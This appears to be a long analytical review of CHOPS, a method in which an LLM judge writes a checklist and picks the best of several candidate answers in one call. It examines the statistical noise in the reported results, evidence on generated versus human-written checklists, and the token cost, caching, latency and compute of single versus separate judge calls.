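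In individual languages, the gains rose and fell as the pool grew, and some dropped below zero. Khairi and colleagues judged the reward model the steadiest selector. They attribute this to its scoring each sample separately, so an odd sample can't affect the other samples' scores. In CHOPS, all the samples share one prompt, so a misleading sample could affect the whole comparison.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody deliberately added a misleading sample to see its effect. With a few hundred requests per language, some unevenness would also be expected even if the selectors were perfectly consistent.

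### How much of this is noise?

Each comparison with the greedy output counts as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If w is the share of wins, l the share of losses and n the number of requests, the standard error of the win-rate gain is

√[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n].

In the English example, 116 wins and 101 losses with n = 250 give w = 0.464, l = 0.404 and a standard error of 5.9 points. The measured gain was 6.0 points, so a 95% interval would run from about −6 to +18. Because that interval includes zero, this result alone can't show that CHOPS helped.

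The number of test requests per language is unclear. Khairi and colleagues list 498 in their description of the data, which would bring the standard error down to about 4 points, but an appendix to the preprint lists 250 for every development and test set. The results are fairly strong evidence for 250. With 250 requests, every gain in a single language must be a multiple of 0.4 points, and every published one is. With 498, the steps would be about 0.2 points, and roughly half the results should fall between the multiples of 0.4. The published version also gives standard errors of 5.4 to 6.1 points for its breakdown by language, which fit 250 requests.

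Averaging over languages and models reduces the error, but it's hard to tell by how much. The 12.8-point gain for CHOPS outside English is an average over two models and six languages. If those twelve results were independent, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. They aren't fully independent, because the requests are translations of the same originals. At worst, if all twelve were perfectly correlated, the standard error would stay near 6 points.

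The gain over greedy output holds up even in the worst case, since 12.8 points is more than twice the standard error of 6. The 1.7-point lead over the reward model does not hold up, because it is only about one standard error in the best case, before allowing for the reward model's own error. The two selectors chose from the same pools and must sometimes have picked the same answer, which would make the error of the difference smaller than the separate errors suggest. Calculating how much smaller would require the results for individual requests.

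The breakdown by language shows the noise more directly. It covers pools without min-p. The preprint labels it as held-out development data, but the published version labels it as test data. The table below compares its English results with the main ones.

| English requests | CHOPS, without min-p | CHOPS, main test | Reward model, without min-p | Reward model, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | +13.6 | +14.4 | +5.2 | +19.6 |
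| Qwen | +7.2 | +7.6 | +12.8 | +2.0 |

For both models, the better selector differs between the two tests. With Aya, CHOPS leads without min-p and the reward model leads in the main test, while with Qwen the order is reversed. Min-p may explain part of this, but it would have to help the reward model greatly with Aya and hurt it greatly with Qwen. CHOPS's scores barely changed, which counts in its favour, but two pairs of numbers are too few to prove that it is more stable.

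### Two changes at once

CHOPS and the reward model differ in format and in the size and training of the models behind them. Even if a precise measurement showed that CHOPS chose better, the advantage could come from joint judging, the checklist, or just Command A.

Language coverage is one example. Command A officially supports 23 languages. Llama 3.1, on which the reward model is based, officially supports eight, including French, German and Spanish but not Japanese, Chinese or Russian. When Command A judged its own answers, the reward model gained an average of 12.0 points in French, German and Spanish, and CHOPS gained 10.4. In Japanese, Chinese and Russian, the reward model gained only 2.9 points and CHOPS gained 11.1. This looks very much like a difference in language skills, but the pattern doesn't appear in the breakdown for Aya and Qwen, so it may be another accident of small samples.

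GPT-4o's role, by contrast, probably favored the reward model. The reward model learned from pairs of answers in which GPT-4o had judged how much better the preferred answer was. GPT-4o also evaluated the final picks, so the reward model had probably learned some of the evaluator's preferences. Khairi and colleagues give this as a reason to consider the reward model a strong competitor.

The cleanest control would be to have Command A score each candidate in a separate call and then compare its picks with those from CHOPS. Khairi and colleagues tried something close to this early on. They published no figures, but said they dropped it because the scores were all similarly high, which is believable. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) works through a case in which a judge gives four candidates the same top score. The choice among them is then random, with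 an expected quality of 0.74 when the best candidate is worth 0.90. Still, a better prompt might have spread the scores out. For instance, a judge that rated each candidate against a checklist would have been a fairer comparison than one asked only for a number.

One published comparison, the breakdown without min-p, used the same judge for both methods: Command A chose answers with CHOPS and also by comparing candidates in pairs. On open-ended requests, CHOPS did better than the pairwise method in all 14 combinations of model and language, with an average gain of 10.1 points against 4.3. That result is hard to attribute to luck, although the combinations share requests and so amount to fewer than 14 independent tests. In mathematics, the gains were nearly the same, at 4.7 and 4.6 points.

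On the earlier development data, though, the pairwise method was slightly ahead, with 7.2 points in English and 8.1 in other languages, against 6.8 and 7.1 for CHOPS. The two sets of results suggest that judging all the candidates at once lowers quality little or not at all compared with judging them in pairs, and may improve it. They don't show what happens with independent scoring, and they don't separate the effect of joint judging from that of the checklist, which requires the comparison with OPS.

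### Replications and newer judges

No independent group appears to have repeated the main comparison. The original team soon moved on to merging answers instead of choosing one. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (October 2025), Khairi, D'souza and colleagues had a judge combine the useful parts of all the candidates into a new answer. They report that merging consistently beat best-of-N across 11 languages and three tasks. This raises the question of whether choosing is the best use of a judge that has already read every candidate, though it doesn't count against CHOPS as a way of choosing.

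There are reasons to select one answer rather than merge several. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trains small reasoning models to compare solutions and select one, cites earlier findings that merged answers are often copies of one of the inputs. It also points out that selection is easier to train, because a program can check every candidate in advance and immediately mark the model's choice as correct or incorrect, whereas a merged answer is new and needs another check.

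Tests with newer judges provide only indirect evidence about CHOPS. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) examines judges that assess AI research agents, which are programs that gather evidence and write up an answer. The judges were less accurate at finding the one verified result among four to seven flawed alternatives than at telling it from a single flawed alternative. Some of that drop is expected, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. But the drop was largest where the judge had to follow an agent's long record of steps. High accuracy on pairs, which was the main reason for choosing Command A, therefore does not guarantee good selection from a pool.

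Khairi and colleagues published results for CHOPS with only one judge, and another model might gain more or less from the same prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) collected 1.07 million scores from four judges in 27 languages, using nine prompting strategies, and found that the effect of a strategy depended on the judge. CHOPS is also a prompting strategy, but the study scored single answers, so it didn't directly test joint judging.

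The seven languages in the original experiments are all well represented in training data, and the researchers expect both the samples and the judging to be worse in languages that aren't. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) supports the concern about judging. It tested a judge model called Jev on benchmarks that cover up to 47 language varieties. When the same material appeared in several languages, Jev's verdicts were more consistent than a Qwen judge's but less consistent than GPT-6.1's, particularly in languages with little training data. So a better judge reduces the problem, but users can't rely on the gains measured in French and Japanese when CHOPS chooses among answers in Swahili or Nepali.

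## Does writing a checklist first improve the choice?

Khairi and colleagues tested the effect of the checklist by comparing checklisted one-pass selection (CHOPS) with plain one-pass selection (OPS), in which the judge still reads all the candidates in one prompt but picks a winner without writing a checklist. On open-ended English requests, OPS gained 9.0 points over greedy output and CHOPS gained 6.8. CHOPS did better in the other six languages, gaining 7.1 points to OPS's 5.3. On mathematics the two were nearly equal.

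With all seven languages weighted equally, the checklist raised the average gain from 5.8 to 7.1 points. This benefit is small, and the checklist made results worse in English.

### Could the pattern be chance?

The four figures are averages over Aya and Qwen on 250 development requests per language. To estimate roughly how much they could vary by chance, suppose CHOPS and OPS pick the same candidate for half the requests, and their picks fare independently on the other half. The standard error of the difference between the two methods is then about 6 points for one model in one language. For English, averaging over two models reduces it to about 4 points. For the other languages, averaging over twelve model-language combinations would reduce it to 1.7 points if the results were independent, but they aren't fully independent, so the error is likely larger.

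On these assumptions, the 2.2-point loss in English is about half a standard error, and the 1.8-point gain in the other languages is about one standard error. These two changes differ by 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so all three results could easily be due to chance.

The results for CHOPS on a second set of requests, with the same judge and sampling method, support the same conclusion. On that set, it gained 10.4 points in English, 3.6 more than it gained in the comparison with OPS. With Aya, its gains there ranged from 2.0 points in Russian to 24.0 in Spanish.

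### What else could explain it

Khairi and colleagues suggest that a checklist written for the task grounds the judge's decision and makes it less sensitive to variation among the samples. Sample quality varies more outside English, so the checklist should help more there. In mathematics the criteria are already explicit, so it should add little. (An item such as "Is the final answer correct?" still leaves the judge to solve the problem.)

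This account fits the gains but doesn't explain the loss in English. Perhaps English candidates are often all decent, and the best one stands out for something a short list of questions doesn't cover, such as tone or insight. One could test both ideas by grouping requests by how much their candidates differ in quality, instead of by language.

The two prompts may also differ in ways other than the checklist. The CHOPS prompt stresses factuality, mentions language and culture, and requires a written explanation before the verdict. Khairi and colleagues print that prompt but not the one for OPS. If the OPS prompt didn't mention culture, that difference might account for some of the gain in Japanese or Russian. If OPS named its winner immediately, the benefit could come from writing out any kind of reasoning first. A cleaner control would use the CHOPS prompt with only the checklist removed.

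### DeepSeek's experiments with self-written principles

Liu, Wang and colleagues studied a similar question at DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), two months before CHOPS appeared. Their judges write "principles", or criteria for the request at hand, and then score the answers. The researchers tested two general-purpose models on difficult chat comparisons (Chat Hard) and a set built around precise instructions (IFEval). The table gives accuracy in percent.

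| Judge | Test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In three of the four rows, judges did very slightly worse when they used their own principles. The exception was Gemma on Chat Hard, which improved by 4.9 points. Gemma was much weaker than GPT-4o on that test, so spelling out what to look for may have helped it more.

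Liu and colleagues made the filtered principles by having GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each example, then keeping the principles that led to the right verdict. These helped in every row, so good criteria seem to improve a judgment. But the filter requires the right answer, which nobody knows when choosing among five new letters. It also keeps some useless principles that happened to accompany a correct verdict. Gemma had the further advantage of using filtered principles written by a stronger model.

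The other experiment tested DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge that Liu and colleagues built from Gemma-2-27B and trained with reinforcement learning to write principles and critiques. Its overall score on four benchmarks was 69.9 with principles and 67.5 without them. When it judged each example eight times and added up the scores, it reached 70.6 with principles and 68.0 without. An ordinary judge built on the same base model scored 67.8, so the trained judge lost its advantage when it didn't write principles.

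Most likely, models can learn to write useful criteria but don't do it reliably without training. The judge in CHOPS had no such training, so a small and uneven effect is unsurprising.

### Tests of generated checklists

TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, inspired the checklist in CHOPS. A model reads the request without seeing any answers and writes a few yes/no questions. A judge then answers them for one response at a time, and each response's score is its share of yes answers. CheckEval, which is slightly older, starts from quality dimensions that people have chosen, such as fluency, and breaks each into yes/no questions that apply to a whole task.

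Zhou and Tan retested TICK and CheckEval with newer models. TICK did best in their test on pairs of answers, getting 75 out of 100 right. CheckEval's scores for 100 news summaries correlated with expert ratings, with correlations ranging from 0.54 for relevance to 0.81 for fluency. Neither test included the same judge without a checklist, so these respectable results don't show that the checklist improved anything.

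*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) did include that control. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, which included using TICK's prompt, writing shorter or longer lists, and revising its own lists. Eight judge models, GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then judged every example ten times. The judges wrote out their reasons before the verdict even when they had no checklist, so the comparison separates the effect of the checklist from that of reasoning in general.

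In 885 pairwise comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, although small models gained only slightly from having one. No method of writing the checklist was consistently best. GPT-4o did worse with self-revised checklists than with none.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where the ten judgments disagreed. This led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, including all six for GPT-4o. Four of the judges showed no significant improvement with any checklist type.

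When the judges instead rated single answers from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively brought no significant improvement in any combination. However, the judges had little human consensus to match, because the experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

In a later step, Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had made a small judge model agree less with human verdicts and removed one item at a time. Removing the item brought the judge closer to the human verdicts in about 40% of cases. This is weak evidence that the items did harm, because most of the changes were tiny and an item with no real effect would also look harmful about half the time. The researchers read 204 of the items with the largest harmful effects and found 177 of them reasonable, so nobody could have caught most of these items just by reading the list.

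### Human checklists help far more

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared checklists written by models with checklists written by people. (Many recent papers call a checklist a rubric.) They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer might be longer, better formatted or more confident than the better one. Expert annotators wrote a checklist for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer.

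| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges did better with their own checklists than with none, but five of them gained less than 5 points. Human checklists added another 22 to 28 points.

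Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs partly because they mislead automatic judges, which is why some judges do worse than a coin flip. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday requests. Still, the judges were clearly able to use a good checklist when they had one, but they couldn't write one themselves.

Using more computation to write the checklists didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini, going from 4 generated checklists per request to 32 lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, and repeated revision also lowered it. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen items from the human list, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own.

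In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had more success by testing each draft checklist on sample answers. Their program writes five checklists, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, then adds missing items and prunes misleading ones. They measured how closely the checklist's ranking of answers matched the ranking from an expert's checklist, where 1 is perfect agreement. One round of additions and pruning raised the average from 0.364 to 0.408, and a second raised it to 0.428. On the pairs from RubricBench, however, the method reached only 59.8%, even when pairs with nearly equal scores were left out. It also needs many calls, which one-pass selection is meant to avoid.

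### Missing and irrelevant criteria

The most serious fault in a checklist is leaving out important criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared checklists from five methods with the human lists. TICK recovered 26% of the human criteria, the lowest share, and CheckEval recovered 54%, the highest. They think CheckEval did best because people supply its starting criteria.

One request in the collection is for Java code that converts every SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human-written checklist required the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic and to say which cases it supports. The generated checklist required particular software libraries and assumed that full coverage was possible. With that list, the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything and rejected the honest one.

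The same fault shows up in requests that a model should refuse. If the checklist describes a complete answer to a dangerous question, a refusal fails nearly every item. On safety questions, judges chose correctly in only 25% to 39% of pairs with generated checklists, compared with 89% to 95% with human checklists.

An answer can also pass the whole list without being better. In a case study in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), answers that met every generated criterion often scored no higher on an expert's checklist.

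Generated lists also contain many extra items. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 54% to 76% of generated items matched nothing on the human list. This is partly because some methods wrote about fifteen items, while most human lists had four to six. A list of fifteen that covered five human criteria once each would still have ten unmatched items (67%), and some of those could be sensible.

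A checklist item can also be too specific. In one prompt, Furuhashi and colleagues told the model to consider what a correct answer might contain. For a calculus problem, the model wrote an item that checks whether the response arrives at 4x + 5. This item works as an answer key if the model solved the problem correctly, but otherwise every correct candidate fails it.

### Items that every candidate passes

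Some checklist items are true of every candidate. "Is the note addressed to the neighbour?" is a fair question about the drum notes, but all five would pass it. Under the weighted pass rate, such an item adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If every item is like this, all the candidates tie.

Even checklists written by humans can fail to separate the answers. In one RubricBench example, two answers giving advice about drinking water passed every item. The judge then made up another criterion and chose the answer it found more in line with healthy habits. A CHOPS judge with only trivial items would likewise get no help from its checklist, and would in effect be doing OPS after writing some extra text.

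*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* describes a remedy called recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). The program tests each item on eight sample answers. If more than two pass, a model splits the item into narrower questions. For the drum notes, "Is the note polite?" might become "Does the note avoid blaming the neighbour?" and "Does it acknowledge that the neighbour needs to practise?" The narrower questions separate the candidates better, but they may count one quality twice.

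### Double counting

In the leap-year example, candidates 1 and 2 each passed four of five questions. Candidate 1 lacked the comparison the parent wanted, and candidate 2 had a factual error. The judge could instead split the comparison question into "Does the answer compare leap years to something a child knows?" and "Is the comparison drawn from everyday life?" Candidate 2 would then pass both and win by five to four despite its factual error, even though neither answer has changed.

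The mathematics behind RRD shows how much overlap costs. Let μ be the vector of the items' "edges", meaning how strongly each tends to favour the better answer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of their errors, and w the vector of their weights. Under the method's assumptions, the bound on the probability of a wrong verdict gets smaller as

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

gets larger. Now suppose there are k equally weighted items, all with edge μ, error variance σ² and correlation ρ between the errors of any two. The ratio becomes

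(μ²/σ²) · k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The last factor is the effective number of independent items in the list. With ρ = 0.5, five items are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more items cannot raise this number above 2.

RRD therefore estimates the correlations from sample answers and reduces the weight of overlapping items. This raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights in four tests. The CHOPS prompt says each question should measure a distinct aspect, which should reduce the overlap. However, no program checks whether the judge follows this instruction.

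A judge's answers to distinct checklist questions can still be related. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when an answer is clearly weaker on some of them, particularly in creative writing. A judge that scores an answer highly for the jar of coins might also score its factual accuracy too highly.

Counting satisfied items also leads to wrong choices when one requirement is essential. In another RubricBench example, the request called for a real National Football League quarterback, and neither answer named one. The judge noticed this but still chose the answer that satisfied four of the five items. Elsewhere, a judge found that an answer lacked the complete code the checklist required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Errors like these help explain why accuracy with human checklists was about 85% at best.

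### Before or after seeing the candidates

A model that writes a blind checklist, from the request alone, can't favour a candidate. A judge that has already seen the answers might like the four-paragraph drum note and then write a checklist item that only that note passes, such as "Does the note mention the noise regulations?" The later comparison would look careful, but the checklist would already have determined the result. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues kept their annotators from seeing the answers.

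A blind checklist can also be reused, though perhaps not with every judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that one model's checklists are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models.

The argument for reading the candidate answers before writing the checklist is that the useful questions depend on how the answers differ. The most striking figures come from experiments with RRD, which cover two judges and two benchmarks. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, while PPE contains human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

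| Checklist | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Blind | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full RRD method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Checklists written without sample answers did much worse than no checklist in all four columns. Writing a simple checklist from sample answers recovered most of that loss, but it beat using no checklist in just one column. Only the full process of splitting, filtering and reweighting gave consistent gains.

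The results for blind checklists seem to conflict with RubricBench, where blind checklists helped all seven judges, by between 1.6 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 19 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). The difference may be partly due to how the verdict is reached. In the RRD experiments, a formula adds up the items, and an answer wins only if its total is higher. The two answers in each JudgeBench pair came from the same model and may often have passed the same generic items and tied. If the program counted ties as errors, accuracy could easily fall below 50%. In RubricBench, the judge had to name a winner and could use its own judgment when the checklist didn't decide between the answers. CHOPS also allows this, so a poor checklist should do less harm there than the second row of the table suggests.

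Other comparisons show smaller differences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares blind lists with lists of the ways sample answers could fail. The researchers preferred the lists based on sample answers for 56% of 50 requests and the blind lists for 38%. GPT-4o rated lists for 500 requests and also preferred those based on sample answers, by 51% to 41%. But the researchers found these lists more comprehensive than the blind ones, while GPT-4o found them less so.

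*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger advantage for long research reports. Checklists that pooled material from many reports won 70% of their matches against other checklists, while model-written ones won 40% and human-written ones 28%. Other reports on a research question may contain relevant facts that a person writing a checklist wouldn't think of.

In Zhou and Tan's small test, a method that contrasts good and bad sample answers got 70 pairs right, and TICK's blind lists did slightly better. On five benchmarks, Tkachenko and colleagues gave sample answers to one model trained to write checklists. On two of them, the model also received expert material, so the improvement there could have come from either the sample answers or the expert material. On the others, agreement with experts rose from 0.225 to 0.301 on consumer questions and fell from 0.361 to 0.267 on a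 set of only 28 professional tasks, while accuracy on RubricBench barely changed, from 52.9% to 52.4%.

In most of these experiments, unlike in CHOPS, the model that wrote the checklist saw sample answers but not the answers that the judge would later compare. It could learn how responses to the request tend to vary without favouring any of the candidates. In CHOPS and DeepSeek-GRM, the judge sees the candidates before it writes its criteria, which gives it the most relevant information but also creates the greatest risk that the criteria will favour one of them. Neither Khairi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a version in which the criteria were written without seeing the candidates, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

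## How much does a single call save?

CHOPS calls the judge once, however many candidates there are, and Khairi and colleagues give this as a main reason for using it. A single call can cost over 95% less than judging every pair of candidates. The saving is smaller when compared with scoring each candidate separately, and the percentage shrinks as the answers get longer. A single call may also take just as long as scoring them separately.

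### Calls

The table shows the number of judge calls for a pool of N candidates. M is the number of extra answers that X-MBR uses as evidence, which was three in the original experiments.

| Method | Calls | N = 5 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOPS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent scoring | N | 5 | 20 |
| All pairs, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | 190 |
| All pairs, both orders | N(N − 1) | 20 | 380 |
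| X-MBR, M = 3 | N(N + M) | 40 | 460 |

The formula for X-MBR includes a comparison of each candidate with itself. Skipping those would leave 35 calls for five candidates.

Khairi and colleagues describe the computational demand of CHOPS as O(1), meaning that it doesn't grow with N. The number of calls stays constant, but the computation grows because each new candidate makes the prompt longer. They also equate the call with one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network, but a model that writes text needs another pass for every token it writes.

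### Tokens

Providers charge by the token, so tokens are a better measure of cost. Suppose the instructions and the request together take P tokens and each answer takes y. The judge then reads

- P + Ny tokens in one pass,
- N(P + y) tokens with independent scoring, and
- N(N − 1)/2 · (P + 2y) tokens for all pairs in one order.

The CHOPS template is a little under 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens. With a request of 200 tokens, P is 600. For five answers of 600 tokens each, the judge reads 3,600 tokens if it compares them all in one pass, 6,000 if it scores each answer independently, and 18,000 if it compares every pair. X-MBR's 40 comparisons require 72,000 tokens.

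One pass saves (N − 1)P tokens over independent scoring, because the judge reads the instructions and request once instead of N times. It still has to read every answer. The saving is therefore 2,400 tokens in this example whether the answers are short or long, and it matters less and less as they grow:

| Tokens per answer | One pass | Independent scoring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 3,500 | 69% |
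| 600 | 3,600 | 6,000 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 10,600 | 13,000 | 18% |
| 6,000 | 30,600 | 33,000 | 7% |

For five short notes about a neighbour's drums, one pass removes most of the reading. For five long research reports, it removes almost none.

### The judge's own writing

OpenAI lists its GPT-6 Sol model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, if the judge writes 200 tokens per call in every format, 1,000 requests with five 600-token answers each would cost $9.20 with CHOPS, $22 with independent scoring and $56 with all pairs compared in one order.

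CHOPS saves $12.80 over independent scoring here, and $8 of that comes from writing one explanation instead of five. The saving depends heavily on the assumed length of the explanation, which will probably be longer when it compares five answers than when it rates one. If the CHOPS judge wrote 600 tokens, the cost of CHOPS would rise to $13.20.

An independent judge could also write less. If it returned only a score of about five tokens, its cost would fall to $12.25, slightly below that of the wordier CHOPS judge. Part of the apparent saving from using one call therefore depends on how much the judge is set up to explain. This choice matters more with a judge that reasons at length before answering, because providers bill for the reasoning as output.

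### Prompt caching

Independent scoring sends the same instructions and request N times, and prompt caching is designed for this kind of repetition. The provider stores the model's internal state for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices per million tokens of $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 for input written to the cache and $1 for input read from it. Anthropic also charges 1.25 times the ordinary price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price for most of its models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2.

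If the first call writes the shared text to the cache and the others read it at a fraction r of the ordinary price, independent scoring costs as much as

P · (1.25 + (N − 1)r) + Ny

ordinary input tokens. The table applies this to five answers of 600 tokens. In the second row, the shared prompt contains a 50,000-token document that the judge needs for checking the answers.

| Shared prompt | One pass | Independent, no cache | Independent, r = 0.1 | Independent, r = 0.025 |
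|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 3,600 | 6,000 | 3,990 | 3,810 |
| 50,000 tokens | 53,000 | 253,000 | 85,500 | 70,500 |

Caching removes nearly all of the difference in input cost for the short prompt. With the document, one pass is still 25% to 38% cheaper, down from 79% without caching.

In practice the short prompt might not benefit from caching, because providers have usually set a minimum length for cached text, often around 1,000 tokens. The first call also has to store the text before the others can reuse it, so sending all five calls at once may mean paying full price for each.

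A single call can cost more than separate calls when the prompt is very long. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Suppose a judge has to pick the best of five AI agents' records, each 60,000 tokens long. With 600 tokens of instructions, a single call has a prompt of 300,600 tokens and costs $6.01 in input. Five separate calls each stay below the threshold and cost $3.03 in total.

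### Time and attention

One call isn't necessarily faster than five. Separate calls can run in parallel, so if the provider has the capacity, scoring five answers independently takes about as long as the slowest call. The ten calls needed to compare every pair can run in parallel too. But a model writes the tokens within a call one after another, so a judge that explains its choice among five answers in one long text may take longer than five parallel judges that each write a line.

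A joint call also can't begin until the last candidate is finished, whereas independent scoring can start on each answer as it arrives. If a sixth candidate arrives later, independent scoring needs one more short call, but CHOPS has to repeat its comparison.

Long prompts also add work in attention, the part of the network where each token draws on all the earlier ones. This work grows with the square of the prompt's length. In the example with 600-token answers, one prompt of 3,600 tokens takes 1.8 times as much attention work as five prompts of 1,200 tokens each.

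The extra work hardly matters for a prompt of 3,600 tokens. In a standard design, attention takes about L/(12d) times as much arithmetic as the rest of the network, where L is the prompt length in tokens and d is the network's width, the number of values that represent each token. With a width of 12,000, that is 2.5% for this prompt. Attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the network at about 144,000 tokens, a length that a pool of agent records can easily reach.

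### Reward models and the size of the judge

A rough calculation suggests that the reward model needs about a third less computation than CHOPS, although Khairi and colleagues list the reward model as O(N) and CHOPS as O(1). Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters. The 111-billion-parameter CHOPS judge reads 3,600 tokens and writes perhaps 200, which takes about 840 trillion operations. The 70-billion-parameter reward model reads the request with one answer at a time, or 4,000 tokens in all, which takes about 560 trillion. It also doesn't have to write any text, which the judge must do one token at a time.

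Both take much more compute than writing the candidates. Writing all five answers with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 51 trillion operations. Khairi and colleagues describe their budget as five times the normal compute, but this leaves out the judge. With CHOPS included, the total is about 70 times the compute needed for a single answer from the small model.

Writing one answer with the large model would take about 180 trillion operations, a fifth of that total. If the large model also writes the candidates, five answers and one CHOPS call take about nine times the compute of one answer.

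Khairi and colleagues recognise the trade-off between a larger pool of candidate answers and a larger judge, and suggest training a small model to imitate the large judge's choices.

### A measured comparison: 15 antenna designs

In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rank 15 simulated antennas by how well each met written requirements. They compared a single call that ranked all 15 with separate calls for all 105 pairs.

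| Method | Calls | Time | Cost | Correlation with the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint call | 1 | 97.66 s | $0.02 | 0.8643 |
| All pairs | 105 | 2,544.8 s | $0.47 | 0.8536 |

The single call replaced 105 pairwise calls but was only about 24 times cheaper and 26 times faster, because it processed and generated much more text than any one comparison. If the pairwise calls ran one after another, each took about 24 seconds on average. If they had run in parallel, all 105 could have finished before the single call did, but their total cost would not have changed.

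Joint ranking's small lead in quality over pairwise judging is probably noise. The lead was only 0.0107, and when Li and colleagues shuffled the antennas into five other orders, the correlation for joint ranking averaged 0.8514 with a standard deviation of 0.0105. The comparison also favours the joint method if "reference ranking" means what it does in most of their paper, a ranking that a model produced with a joint call. The result still makes it hard to justify making 105 calls on a task like this one, where each candidate is a compact set of measurements.

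### A measured comparison: eight systems in SEAL

A second comparison is less favourable to the single call. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took benchmarks on which the best AI systems score nearly the same and tried to rank the systems by judging the quality of their answers. Each task had eight candidate answers, one from each system. The costs below cover 162 programming tasks at $2 per million input tokens and $17 per million output tokens, without caching. The last two columns cover four benchmarks and measure agreement with a ranking based on all pairs. The correlation is the average of the four published figures.

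| Method | Calls per task | Tokens (millions) | Cost | Average rank correlation | Same top system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint call | 1 | 1.00 | $6.74 | 0.79 | 2 of 4 |
| Independent scoring | 8 | 4.86 | $17.10 | 0.89 | 3 of 4 |
| Independent scoring with a fixed rubric | 8 | 3.98 | $25.46 | 0.55 | 2 of 4 |
| Knockout without checklist refinement | 8 | 10.39 | $47.62 | 0.82 | 3 of 4 |
| SEAL | 11.9 | 12.83 | $58.67 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 |
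| All pairs | 28 | 37.57 | $173.79 | 1 (the reference) | The reference |

The joint call cost $10.36 (61%) less than independent scoring but agreed less well with the reference. On the programming tasks alone, the correlation was 0.69 for the joint call and 0.95 for independent scoring. Of the methods that cost more than independent scoring, only the full set of pairs did better on those tasks.

These figures are limited evidence about CHOPS. The reference was itself a model's judgment, and the comparison tested how well judges rank whole systems over many tasks, not how well they choose one answer to one request. There were only four benchmarks, so the difference between two correct winners and three is a single benchmark. Unlike CHOPS, the joint judge ranked all eight answers without first writing a checklist for the task.

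Roughly 70% of the saving came from input tokens. Total output fell by only a third, because a joint call produced about 1,980 output tokens, while each of the eight independent calls it replaced produced about 380. The programs being judged were short and the instructions long, which is the most favourable case for one pass but also the case where caching helps most. If both methods used the same instructions, a cache like OpenAI's could have lowered the bill for independent scoring from $17 to about $11.

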